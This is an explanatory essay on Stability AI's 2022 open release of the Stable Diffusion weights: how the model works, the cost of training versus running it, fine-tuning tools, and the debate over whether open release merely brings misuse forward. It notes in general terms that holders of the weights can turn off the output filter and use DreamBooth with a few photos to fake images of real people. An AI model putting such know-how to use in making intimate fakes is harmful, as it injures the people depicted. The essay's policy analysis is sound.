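# Open release of image-generation model weights and its effect on how fast the capability spreads

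## What is published when an image model's weights are released

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. What it can draw depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website; these models are called closed. Others publish the weights as a file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model, alter it and pass it on; these models are called open-weight. Stability AI, a start-up in London, published the weights of a model called Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. People have argued ever since about whether publishing weights makes the ability to generate images spread faster, and whether it changes anything besides the speed. Much of that disagreement depends on what a downloader receives, and therefore on how the model works.

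### From a sentence to a picture

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the developer's software mixes random noise into a captioned picture and has a neural network predict the noise that was added. It repeats this over many millions of pictures. Once the network does this well, it can make a new picture from noise alone by repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it.

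Early diffusion models did all this directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time for the most powerful ones at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and the time to generate 50,000 samples at about five days on a newer one. Most of the data in a digital picture describes detail too fine for the eye to notice, so much of that computation made no visible difference. They instead compressed the picture first and removed noise in the compressed version, which they call the latent space. Stable Diffusion follows their design.

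A text encoder first turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its encoder. OpenAI, which developed the rival DALL·E 2, had made CLIP open source, as it notes in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

Noise removal comes next and is the model's central task. The software fills a small block with random numbers, and a network called a UNet cleans it up step by step. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the university research group behind the original design, gives the dimensions. Compression shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 colour picture goes from 786,432 numbers to a block of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers. The network therefore handles one forty-eighth as many numbers at every step, and CompVis used 50 steps in its own tests. The prompt guides each step through cross-attention, in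 which the network compares every location in the block with every part of the encoded prompt and draws most on the parts that match best.

Finally a decoder expands the clean block into a full-size picture, in a single pass.

The rule that governs the training fits on one line:

L = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖² ]

Here z_t is a compressed picture after the software has added noise of strength t, and ε is the noise it added. The caption is y, its encoded form is τ(y), and ε_θ(…) is the network's estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the numbers θ to minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise, averaged over the training set. Those numbers, together with the ones inside the encoder and decoder, are the weights. The file contains no library of pictures, although CompVis observed that the model had partly memorised some images that recur in its training data.

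### The file and the machine that runs it

The UNet has 860 million weights and the text encoder 123 million, according to a copy of the developers' notes on Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models. At the standard four bytes per weight, these take up about 3.9 gigabytes, not counting the part that compresses and decodes pictures. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) gives the total size as around 4.2 gigabytes, about the same as a high-definition film.

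Running the model requires a graphics card with enough memory to hold the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* put the requirement at under 10 gigabytes of video memory and said a consumer card could produce a picture in a few seconds. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the figure as 6.9 gigabytes. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, singled out the low memory requirement as the model's notable feature, because people could run it at home on fairly cheap equipment.

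Training was another matter. CompVis reported 150,000 processor-hours on 256 data-centre chips, which comes to about 24 days of continuous work. Whoever downloads the file gets the product of those hours without repeating any of them. (Many later open-weight image models are larger and need more memory, but the same gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it remains.)

### What possession allows

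Someone who has an image model's weights can generate pictures without going through an operator. With a closed service, the user sends a prompt to the operator's computers and gets a picture back only if the operator's checks allow it.

People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account, and nobody else sees the prompts or the results. This privacy is useful to a designer with confidential work, but it also removes a source of information about misuse. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Nobody can calculate such rates for copies of Stable Diffusion on private computers, because the images don't pass through a company's servers as DALL·E 2's did.

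Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of new pictures, so that it draws certain subjects or styles better. DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers published in the same month as Stable Diffusion, does this for one particular subject, such as a pet, product or person. Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat* that DreamBooth needs as few as three to five example pictures. They saw this as the main new danger, because older ways of faking pictures of a specific person took many more examples of that person, or more time and skill.

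Fine-tuning normally produces a new file as large as the old one. Adapters avoid this. The most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's numbers unchanged and stores a correction to add to them. If one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a complete correction would be another million numbers. LoRA instead stores two thin grids, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, which hold 16,000 numbers in all and multiply to give a full-size correction. An adapter for an image model may therefore take up megabytes where the model takes gigabytes, which makes adapters easy to trade. An adapter works only with the base model it corrects, so a large exchange of adapters can develop only around weights that many people have.

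A release may also include an output filter, a separate program that checks finished pictures and blocks some of them. Stable Diffusion's filter compares each picture with a fixed set of unwanted concepts, as DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* explains. The file list of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* shows the filter in its own folder, next to those of the text encoder, the UNet and the decoder. The model makes the same pictures whether or not the filter runs, and whoever holds the files decides whether to run it. Stability AI included the filter by default and announced that users could readily adjust it. CompVis warned in the model card that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use" without further safety mechanisms. The developers in effect left each recipient to supply those mechanisms.

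The same weights can also be offered through a service with safeguards. Casper and colleagues noted that Hugging Face opened a public page in September 2022 where anyone could try Stable Diffusion with automatic filtering. The page had roughly the limits of a closed model, but these did not apply to people who downloaded the weights from the same site.

### Degrees of openness, and why none of them reverses

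The word "release" covers several arrangements, which differ in what outsiders receive and in what the developer can still do afterwards.

| Kind of release | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Pictures, in answer to prompts | Filter, monitor, change or withdraw the model |
| Gated research access | The weights, once the developer approves an application | Choose the recipients and set terms for them |
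| Open weights | The weights, without approval | Set licence terms; publish other versions |
| Full open source | Weights, code and training data, under a licence that permits any use | Publish other versions |

Stable Diffusion went through two of these stages in one month. The result was close to open source, which is what its developers and most journalists called it. The code was public, and the training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of captioned images from the web. But the model's licence forbids certain uses, and a strict definition of open source does not allow such restrictions.

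Gated access limits the weights to approved recipients, but any one of them can undo it by passing the file on. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked some days before the public release.

A developer cannot take back weights once they are published. The operator of a closed service can change the model for every user overnight, but a downloaded copy sits on a private disk, needs no contact with the developer, and will run in ten years exactly as it runs today. If the developer deletes the original page, people can still use and share existing copies. A better or safer successor does not displace them either, because nobody has to install it. In a policy submission written before Stable Diffusion 3 came out, Stability AI stated that people had downloaded its models over 150 million times. Some people may have downloaded more than one copy, but a recall would have to reach all of them. Interest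 in old versions also continues after newer ones appear. Stability AI was already recommending version 1.4 on the day of the public release, yet the page for version 1.1 has since shown 69,003 downloads in a single month, although such counters also register automatic fetches.

### The events of 2022

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), and the researchers advised it to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI announced the model on 6 April, and that spring about 400 people could use it, including employees, board members, and selected academics and artists.

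Casper and colleagues counted ten safeguards around DALL·E 2:

- OpenAI curated the training data.
- It tested the model itself.
- It had outsiders attack the model.
- It kept the architecture and weights to itself.
- It made applicants register and explain what they wanted the model for.
- It made them wait.
- It filtered prompts.
- It filtered finished pictures.
- It suspended or banned people who kept entering suspicious prompts.
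- It updated the system as problems came up.

Of OpenAI's safeguards for DALL·E 2, only the curation of the training data directly affects the weights. The two rounds of testing could inform changes to the model, but the other seven safeguards all depend on OpenAI controlling the service or the file, and would have stopped working for anyone who obtained a copy. Casper and colleagues thought the safeguards as a whole worked very well while they were in place. They knew of no clear case in which anyone had got particularly offensive pictures out of DALL·E 2, though they acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal.

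OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes in detail how the company curated its training data. OpenAI built classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred labelled examples of each category and adding more where the classifiers did badly. It set them to err towards removing too much, and they removed roughly 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it. It also had a stronger bias towards men, because the filters had removed more pictures of women. The word "woman" became 14% rarer in the captions, and the word "man" only 6%. OpenAI removed most of this distortion by giving the under-represented pictures more weight in training. It justified the strict threshold on the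 grounds that a developer can easily teach a finished model something new but can hardly make it forget. This matters for open weights too, because anyone who holds the weights can teach the model new things, including some that the developer deliberately left out.

In May, Jang announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2. On 20 July, the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It explained that it rejected both uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

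Stability AI moved faster with Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had led the work on the model, and Stability AI had supplied the computers. In the second week of August, it gave just over a thousand researchers access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Hugging Face hosted the weights for people the developers approved. The public release followed on 22 August. Within a week, Willison was describing plug-ins for image editors and a version for Apple laptops, all made by outsiders.

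OpenAI dropped its waiting list in late September, when it had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million pictures a day. Before the weights of its own model were public, Stability AI had claimed that about 10,000 testers of its hosted version were making 1.7 million pictures a day. These figures come from the companies and are hard to check, but judging by them, a great many people could have made pictures in 2022 even if nobody had published weights. The August release gave people their own copy of the model, though Rombach and colleagues had already put smaller pretrained models online with their paper.

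### Mostaque's reasons and the first objections

Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive of Stability AI and a former hedge-fund manager, defended the release mainly as a question of who should control the technology. He told the columnist Parmy Olson, in a piece carried by the Taipei Times, that such models should not be in the hands of "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". On the podcast Hard Fork (2022) he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression". The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* quoted him as saying that only Stability AI's 75 employees had voting rights, which he presented as a reason to trust the company with the technology. He also told Olson that Stability AI would charge for special access to the system and sell licences to generate famous characters.

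He was fairly candid about harm. In The Verge's *Anyone can use this AI art generator*, he conceded that people had already made "amazingly hateful things" with the model. He expected 99% of users to mean well, though he offered no evidence for the figure, and he thought the public would learn to distrust pictures. When Olson pressed him on the disruption ahead, he said "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

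That last reply is an early version of the claim that a release changes only the date. It seems to conflict with his argument, in an interview with the financial-technology company Mercury, that only the big technology companies and well-funded outsiders like himself could build such models. If so few could build one, and Google and OpenAI had declined to publish theirs, it is hard to see who else was about to publish one. He did tell Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated his model, but they did so after his team had shown how.

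*Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, a letter on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the release and praised Stability AI for coming closer to "open AI" than OpenAI had. Stability AI later argued for open release in *Stable Safety*, on the grounds that researchers and authorities can examine an open model for themselves.

Olson agreed that a few monopolies should not be the only gatekeepers, but she objected to the word "democratizing" because a democracy has institutions of oversight and Stable Diffusion had almost none. Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had deliberated on a chat forum about when it would be safe to publish. Casper and colleagues weighed the harm that intimate fakes do to victims against the benefits of image generators, found few benefits beyond entertainment, and concluded that the harm outweighed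 them. A reader replied under their post that free software matters to artists who cannot pay for commercial software, and that the law should deal with abusers. The reply makes a fair point about the benefits, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about victims, because Casper and colleagues had also described police telling victims to "go offline".

Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California, took the objection to government in a letter to the National Security Advisor and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements, has the text, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) dates it to 22 September. Eshoo wrote that people had immediately begun misusing the model, including to make violent and pornographic pictures, some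 of them of real people, and that Stability AI "knew or should have known" this would happen. She accused the company of taking no discernible steps to prevent it, which was too strong, because her own letter mentions the output filter. She argued more convincingly that users could easily get round a filter that came with open code, so Stable Diffusion could produce what DALL·E 2 blocked. She added that nobody could know how much illegal material people were making, because they made it on their own computers.

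Eshoo did not oppose wide access in itself, and she mentioned her own bill for a national research cloud. She compared image models to nuclear technology, which has both peaceful and terrible uses, and urged the government to consider export controls on "unsafe" releases. Such controls might have delayed the next model, but they could not have retrieved the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already been public for a month. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, alleged moral panic in the title of its October response. According to DataGuidance, Eshoo wrote to the same two offices again on 18 October, this time about AI and biological security, and cited Stable Diffusion as an example of the harm that models without adequate safeguards can do.

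## The argument that a release only brings forward what was coming

Mostaque's reply to Olson, that the disruption would have come without him, is a brief version of a common defence of open release. People who use this defence accept that a release makes something happen sooner but deny that this matters much. However, a release can make several things happen sooner, and the defence may be plausible for one but false for another.

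### Three things a release can speed up

An open release most directly widens access to an ability that already exists. OpenAI's users could already turn sentences into convincing pictures when Stable Diffusion gave the same ability to anyone with a suitable graphics card. In her Taipei Times column, Olson compared Stable Diffusion with Adobe Photoshop, which might still be better for faking an embarrassing photo of a politician. But Stable Diffusion was free and took far less skill, because a user could keep generating pictures until one looked convincing.

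Tools and altered versions may also appear sooner. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* credits well-funded research teams with making new base models and outside programmers with turning them into usable tools. Its main example is DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a particular subject. The first version for Stable Diffusion needed a lot of memory, so volunteers had good reason to reduce that requirement. They could do this without a better base model, as long as they had the weights of an existing one.

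Finally, a release might speed up improvements in the best models. A participant in the forum thread *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* describes a process in which open weights lead to more research, research leads to profitable applications, and profits lead to investment in the next advance. The thread's example, that Stable Diffusion led to LoRA, is imperfect because researchers had introduced LoRA for language models in 2021, before Stable Diffusion existed. The thread also mentions an opposing effect, which is that open weights let more people do safety research.

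Mostaque said in a November 2022 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, that open source would always lag behind closed source because closed developers can start from the open model and go further. By his account, Midjourney, a closed image service, mixed Stable Diffusion into its third version and then did something completely different for its fourth. The open release therefore had some effect on the most advanced models, though apparently a brief one. Someone who wants to harass an acquaintance does not need the world's best model, so the dispute about abuse is mostly about access and tools.

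### The argument in three premises

According to the acceleration-only argument, a release makes little difference because it changes only the date at which a capability becomes public. It needs three premises:

1. A comparable open model would soon have appeared anyway.
2. The release changes the date and nothing else.
3. Having the capability that much earlier matters little.

The lead time is the number of months between a release and the date a comparable open model would otherwise have appeared. If premise 1 is false, the lead time may be very long. If premise 2 is false, the release has a lasting effect, for example because the published model is easier to misuse than the one that would have come later. The sections "Whether a comparable open model would have appeared anyway" and "Whether it matters which model is released, or only when" cover the evidence on these two premises.

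The argument needs premise 3 as well as the first premise, which people often assert alone as if it settled the matter. A disease that will eventually reach a town still does more damage if it arrives before the vaccine. Whether premise 3 is true depends on simple arithmetic and on what people do with the extra time.

### What five months cost in an invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, abuse climbs for a while after the release of a capable open image model and then levels off at 1,000 cases a month. Developer A publishes such a model today. If A had held back, developer B would have published an equivalent model five months later.

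Let F(T) be the number of cases in the first T months after a release. By month T, A's release has led to F(T) cases, whereas B's would have led to F(T − 5). The cost of the lead time is the difference:

F(T) − F(T − 5)

The difference between the two histories' total cases is the number of cases in the latest five months. Once abuse has levelled off at 1,000 cases a month, that difference is 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 and stays there, however slow the climb was. After ten years, the totals differ by only about 4%, which is why premise 3 can look reasonable even though the difference is still 5,000 cases.

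If protective measures, such as new laws, better policing and quicker removal of images, together cut abuse to 100 cases a month, the effect of an earlier release depends on what determines when they start. If nobody acts until the harm is visible, the measures might start 24 months after the release, whenever that is. Releasing five months earlier then brings the measures forward by five months too, and the difference shrinks to 5 × 100 = 500 cases. If the measures instead start on a fixed date, because a legislature was already working on them, A's release adds five months at the full rate before they begin, and the difference remains 5,000 cases.

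The argument is even stronger if abuse grows with something that no release affects, such as the falling price of graphics cards. In that case, A's release adds only five months of low-level abuse at the start. At 50 cases a month, that would make 250 extra cases, after which the monthly number would be the same with or without A's release.

All of this assumes that A's and B's models are equally easy to misuse. Suppose instead that abuse of B's model would have levelled off at 800 cases a month. A's model would then lead to 200 more cases every month, even if both developers would have published on the same day. This gap would match the 5,000 cases from the lead time after 25 months, and after 48 months it would be 9,600 cases and still growing. An argument only about the release date would therefore soon leave out the larger part of the harm.

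The argument about lead time applies to benefits as well. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, Andrew Ng expected image generators to help people who have ideas but cannot draw, make skilled artists more efficient, and supply training pictures for other AI systems, such as self-driving cars. If five months hardly matter for abuse, they hardly matter for these benefits either, unless someone can show why the two should differ. Mostaque thought a head start was valuable in business. He told Weights & Biases that somebody would eventually turn India's film music into material for AI models, and that Stability AI was doing it five years before anyone else would have.

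### "Not this soon"

In a longer version of their 2022 post, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew conceded that generators for offensive content "were probably always inevitable", but "not this soon". By their count, less than five months had passed between the DALL·E 2 paper and the public release of Stable Diffusion. They argued that a delay gives regulation and safety work a better chance of keeping up. They assumed that at least some protective measures would advance over time even without a release.

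Another reason they gave was that the generators need not have come from companies that took ineffective precautions, claimed to be blameless and made large profits. This reason concerns blame, so it could hold even if the lead time had added few cases. A further reason was their hope that people could still avoid the same pattern with more powerful systems.

They advised against developing risky capabilities, with one exception. If a capability is inevitable within a certain time, and the only choice is between a more and a less dangerous version, it may be right to build the less dangerous one. Stability AI could hardly have claimed this exception, because its model had fewer restrictions than the one it imitated.

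They also held OpenAI partly responsible for Stable Diffusion, because OpenAI's paper gave many details of the method and because knowing that something works makes it easier to get funding for a copy. If they are right, each disclosure makes the next one more likely, and developers help create the inevitability they later cite. Latent Space reports speculation that the reception of Stable Diffusion encouraged the open release of a speech-to-text model, which is weak evidence for this pattern.

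The first commenter under the post argued that if OpenAI refused to do this work, someone else would, and that to stop people from making and sharing image models, a government would have to intrude on the open internet far more than the risks justified. One of the three researchers replied that they did not want bans, and that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission already had considerable powers. This answer was limited, because the post itself says that the commission usually acts after harm has occurred, and that its privacy case against Google depended on promises Google had made to users, whereas OpenAI and Stability AI had promised little about how their models would behave. A later reply made the better point that coordination is easiest before the first such system appears, because few organisations can originate one but many can copy it. Image generators had already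 appeared by then, so it was too late to coordinate at that stage.

The same commenter asked how many people were being harmed, and wondered whether it was 100 a year. The reply cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. Those deepfakes were made with older methods, and the study counted fakes rather than victims, so the figure cannot show how much harm a few extra months of Stable Diffusion caused.

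Much of the debate was about the value of entertainment. The commenter imagined someone in the 1910s rejecting film because it was merely entertaining and useful for propaganda. The researcher answered that film had obvious uses in education and communication. Another commenter thought that image models did too, for instance in explaining research, and added that society does not restrict cameras even though people use them to commit sex crimes. Casper and colleagues replied that a model for explaining research could be trained on a much narrower set of pictures and would then be less risky. The commenters were right that the post had dismissed the benefits too quickly. The comparison with cameras is less convincing, since someone with an image model does not have to get near the victim, as a voyeur does.

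Another commenter wanted to regulate use instead of creation. The commenter argued that societies restrict what people may do with gene editing but welcome research into the technique, and that legislators could treat image generation the same way. They could, for example, reverse their choice to leave deepfake pornography mostly legal. The reply accepted this in principle but pointed out that nobody yet had good technical means of enforcing such rules, and proposed delaying more powerful successors until someone did. Rules on use take time to write and enforce, and they are harder to enforce when people generate images on their own machines, so someone who favours such rules also has a reason to want more time before the capability spreads.

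A user who had tried Stable Diffusion for a week commented that realistic fakes took a great deal of time and were probably easier to make in Photoshop. The researchers answered that they were worried about the fine-tuning tools and simpler interfaces that were then appearing. Both may have been right. But outsiders made those tools for a model whose weights they already had, so an earlier release let them start earlier. That counts against the hopeful variant of the example, in which a release adds only a few months in which little happens.

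### What people did with the time that passed

If delay is valuable because it lets people prepare, it matters how they used the time they had. Between April and August 2022, OpenAI improved the safeguards on its own service, but these could not restrain anyone else's model. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's report on the risks of DALL·E 2 did not discuss copies by other developers, apart from a passing remark that the system might accelerate both good and bad uses. This was odd, because others had already imitated GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Stability AI gave researchers the weights about two weeks before releasing them to everyone. Eshoo wrote her letter a month after the release, when people had already misused the model. This gives some support to the view that protective measures follow visible harm, so an earlier release brings them forward.

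The years before 2022 are less encouraging. Face-swapped pornography attracted wide attention in late 2017, so the harm was visible for almost five years before Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022. In that time a few American states made it a crime to disclose intimate deepfakes, but victims often still met with indifference. The Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, published its final report on intimate image abuse in July 2022. The commenter who wanted to regulate use complained that the report's proposals would ban sharing such fakes but leave creating them legal.

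So visible harm had led to little protection, and some of the protection that was coming was not a response to Stable Diffusion. Institutions that need years to respond probably do not respond five months sooner because one model comes out five months sooner. On this evidence, the harm from a lead time is probably closer to the 5,000 cases in the invented example than to the 500. But the same slowness weakens Casper and colleagues' case for delay. Five more months would probably not have produced much new law or safety work, and the main gain would have been five fewer months of abuse.

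### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The value of time also depends on who can use what a developer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps those who want to stop them. They wrote two years before Stable Diffusion and were thinking mainly of text generators, but much of their framework also applies to image generators.

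Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, or if they cannot apply it. The greatest gains therefore go to people in between, who can use the published work but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Its extent depends on what the developer publishes: a scientific insight mainly helps other experts, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot pay for the training. Stable Diffusion was expensive to train but runs on a home computer, so its zone included a very large number of people. A few states and companies could have trained such a model themselves, but that has little bearing on how much the release helped everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about disinformation, where they advise considering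 all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

Defenders gain if an effective remedy exists and is easy to spread. This is often true of software flaws, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every building. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are often very hard to change. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. It helps even less with intimate images, which can humiliate someone even when everyone knows they are fake.

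Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They considered only the security benefits, so their conclusion does not apply to openness as a whole.

Their framework also explains why the same delay can help much more in one field than in another. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over several months. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who had made their own version, objected that in computer security the delay is often only about a month. But a month is enough there because someone is using it to write a patch. If nobody can write one, a longer delay may only postpone the harm, though that still helps the people who would have been harmed in the meantime.

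Researchers sometimes say that their publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this argument entirely, and would have researchers ask instead what decision they would "want rolled out across the whole field". Suppose that three developers could each publish a similar model within a few months of one another. Each could truthfully say that its own release changed little, but if all three had held back, the model might not have appeared for years. However, the rule does not help forecast what one release will change, because the other developers may publish regardless. It is useful only for setting a norm, and only if there is some way to get others to follow it. The first commenter raised this problem in objecting to Casper and colleagues.

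### Developers who appeal to inevitability

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven members of a project that makes free face-swapping software. The interviewees cannot represent open-source developers in general, because all eleven identified as men and the researchers chose the project for its unusually public stand on ethics. The software also required a good deal of manual work from users, unlike a finished image model. But the project's members defended themselves much as defenders of open weights do.

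Many of the interviewees considered further development inevitable because the original face-swapping algorithm had already spread widely. They said that if they closed the project, people would turn to its competitors. One leader argued that even the people behind a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software would otherwise have used another program. The interviewees thought restrictions would merely "delay" the technology and counted this as a reason against restrictions, which takes premise 3 for granted.

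Some went further and argued that wide circulation inoculates society, because the more fakes people see, the less they will trust what they see. Mostaque, too, expected the public to adjust in this way. If this is right, an earlier release is beneficial. But Shevlane and Dafoe had already pointed out that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too. Inoculation also does little for the victims of intimate fakes, who suffer whether or not viewers are deceived.

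The project's leaders acted as if they could influence how the software was used. They banned people who asked for help with pornographic fakes, and they expected this to discourage such uses. One participant thought that restrictions in the software would stop many abusers, because most only wanted the result and would not know how to remove the restrictions. Others objected that someone would publish an unrestricted copy and that users would move to it, and to a community with no rules. This objection is serious, and it also applies to image models, since one skilled person can make an altered version and share it with everyone else.

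Widder and colleagues were sceptical of the appeal to inevitability. They cited the philosopher Daniel Chandler, who holds that societies can abandon even large and complex technical systems if they have the political will. They acknowledged how hard this would be when many companies, states and volunteers are developing the same thing without coordination. But they also noticed that their interviewees tended to overlook their own choices. One leader lamented that the project's open-source licence gave him no control over how people used the software, although he had helped choose the licence.

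## What people did with the weights once they were public

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, it recommended Nvidia graphics chips and promised versions for Apple laptops and AMD chips later. Volunteers had the model running on Macs within days. On 26 August, Morten (2022) published installation instructions in *Setting up Stable Diffusion for MacOS*. By the end of the month, Replicate had published a second guide, *Run Stable Diffusion on your M1 Mac’s GPU* (2022), which described the process as "a little fiddly" and gave all the credit to people who had worked it out together on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

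### Running the model on ordinary machines

A Mac app soon made even the guides unnecessary for many people. Geerling, a technology blogger who had struggled to get several other versions to run reliably, typed a prompt into the app and got a picture in about a minute on a MacBook Air. Apple engineers later released code that helps the model run on Macs and iPhones (Orhon, Siracusa and Wadhwa, *Stable Diffusion with Core ML on Apple Silicon*).

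The memory requirement also fell. Before the release, PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* gave an expensive gaming card as an example of hardware that could run the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* considered even the lower requirement on release day out of reach for most users. But The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 open-source alternative Stable Diffusion is now available* (2022) reported that an Nvidia card with a little over 4 gigabytes of memory was enough if the images were not too large.

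Some outsiders had started work before the public release. On 16 August, the programmer basujindal (2022) opened a GitHub page, *stable-diffusion*, for what became a popular low-memory version. It splits the model into parts so that the graphics card never holds all of it at once, which makes it slower. A later rewrite, *Inference of Stable Diffusion in pure C/C++*, needs about 2.3 gigabytes of memory for a standard picture, or 1.8 with one more optimisation. Its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because it can also run on a computer's main processor, without a graphics card. Ordinary memory is cheaper than graphics memory, so comparing the figures directly understates the practical gain.

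People without a suitable computer could use the model through a browser. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, within 72 hours of the release outsiders had made notebooks that run the model on Google's computers, a plug-in for the design program Figma, and a search engine for prompts and the resulting pictures. Stability AI's website offered up to 200 free pictures and then charged £10 for 1,000. The newsletter's writer used that website and remarked that most people do not care about weights and code.

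A cheap closed service would have worked just as well for those people. But because the weights were public, Replicate, Hugging Face and anyone else with servers could also offer the model, and no provider could cut off another's users.

### DreamBooth and the tools that needed weights

Other programmers used the weights in ways that no website would have allowed. Google's researchers had developed DreamBooth on the company's own image model, Imagen. Google refused to release Imagen because of concerns about bias, harassment and misinformation, as The Washington Post reported in *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022). Outsiders could read how DreamBooth worked but could not use it on Imagen.

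Stable Diffusion gave them a substitute. According to Latent Space, it took 12 days for a public version of DreamBooth that worked with Stable Diffusion to appear, and another 25 for programmers to cut the system requirements by 79%. By 8 October, 47 days after Stable Diffusion's release, DreamBooth ran in 8 gigabytes of memory, an amount available on consumer graphics cards. Two people with no connection to the original team did most of this work: Xavier Xiao, a researcher from Singapore who worked for Amazon's cloud business, and Shivam Shrirao, an engineer in India. Matteo Serva, from Italy, helped them.

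Imagen shows why the weights mattered so much. Someone had written a public version of its code within three days of Google's paper in May 2022, but the code couldn't make good pictures until somebody paid for the training. Latent Space puts the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. Mostaque hinted that the true figure was much lower, but he also said that the team had used 13 times as much computing on experiments.

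Some of what volunteers made for Stable Diffusion did not require public weights. They wrote beginners' guides and collected prompts in searchable galleries, which users of a closed service can also do. OpenAI counted more than 100,000 people sharing pictures and feedback in the chat forum for its closed model, DALL·E 2. Plug-ins for image editors need only a way to call the model, and OpenAI was testing one with several customers by late September. But people did need the weights to reduce the model's memory requirement, speed up its inner workings or train it further.

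Control over composition falls somewhere in between. Willison had tried to recreate his own photographs with DALL·E and could never get the layout right from words alone. A week after the release, he admired a detailed picture of a domed city in a desert that someone had made by giving Stable Diffusion a crude sketch and a prompt. Closed services were also adding ways to edit pictures that summer. Latent Space could not establish who invented two of these techniques, filling in part of a picture and extending it beyond its edges. OpenAI had hinted at them first, but they became widespread through open interfaces, so in this case publication probably sped up adoption more than invention.

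Nobody has a full count of the altered versions. By March 2025, the low-memory version by basujindal had 472 forks (copies under other people's accounts), and 3,135 users had marked it as a favourite. These numbers show that many programmers were interested in one small project, but a fork may contain a new program or no changes at all. GitHub also holds mainly code, whereas people usually share fine-tuned models and adapters on other sites or keep them private. Orhon and colleagues wrote that an "expansive ecosystem" had grown up within weeks, including methods to personalise the model and make it understand languages other than English. But the first gains may have been the easiest. Latent Space mentions that some people were already worried about diminishing returns that autumn.

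### Whether closed developers changed course

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E 2 on 28 September 2022, 37 days after the release of Stable Diffusion. The Verge noted in *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately* that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were much easier to access and had drawn attention away from DALL·E. OpenAI's stated reason was that months of real use had helped it improve its filters and its detection of misuse. It did not mention competitors.

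OpenAI had been loosening its rules since before Stable Diffusion's release in August. In June it let users post realistic faces on social media, and in July it began admitting people from its waiting list much faster. A week before it dropped the list, it let users upload and edit photographs with realistic faces. Midjourney, which did not release its weights, had also opened to the public in July. The order of events cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to Stable Diffusion, to Midjourney or to neither. But The Washington Post concluded that newcomers, some of whom had opened their code, had weakened OpenAI's ability to lead by example.

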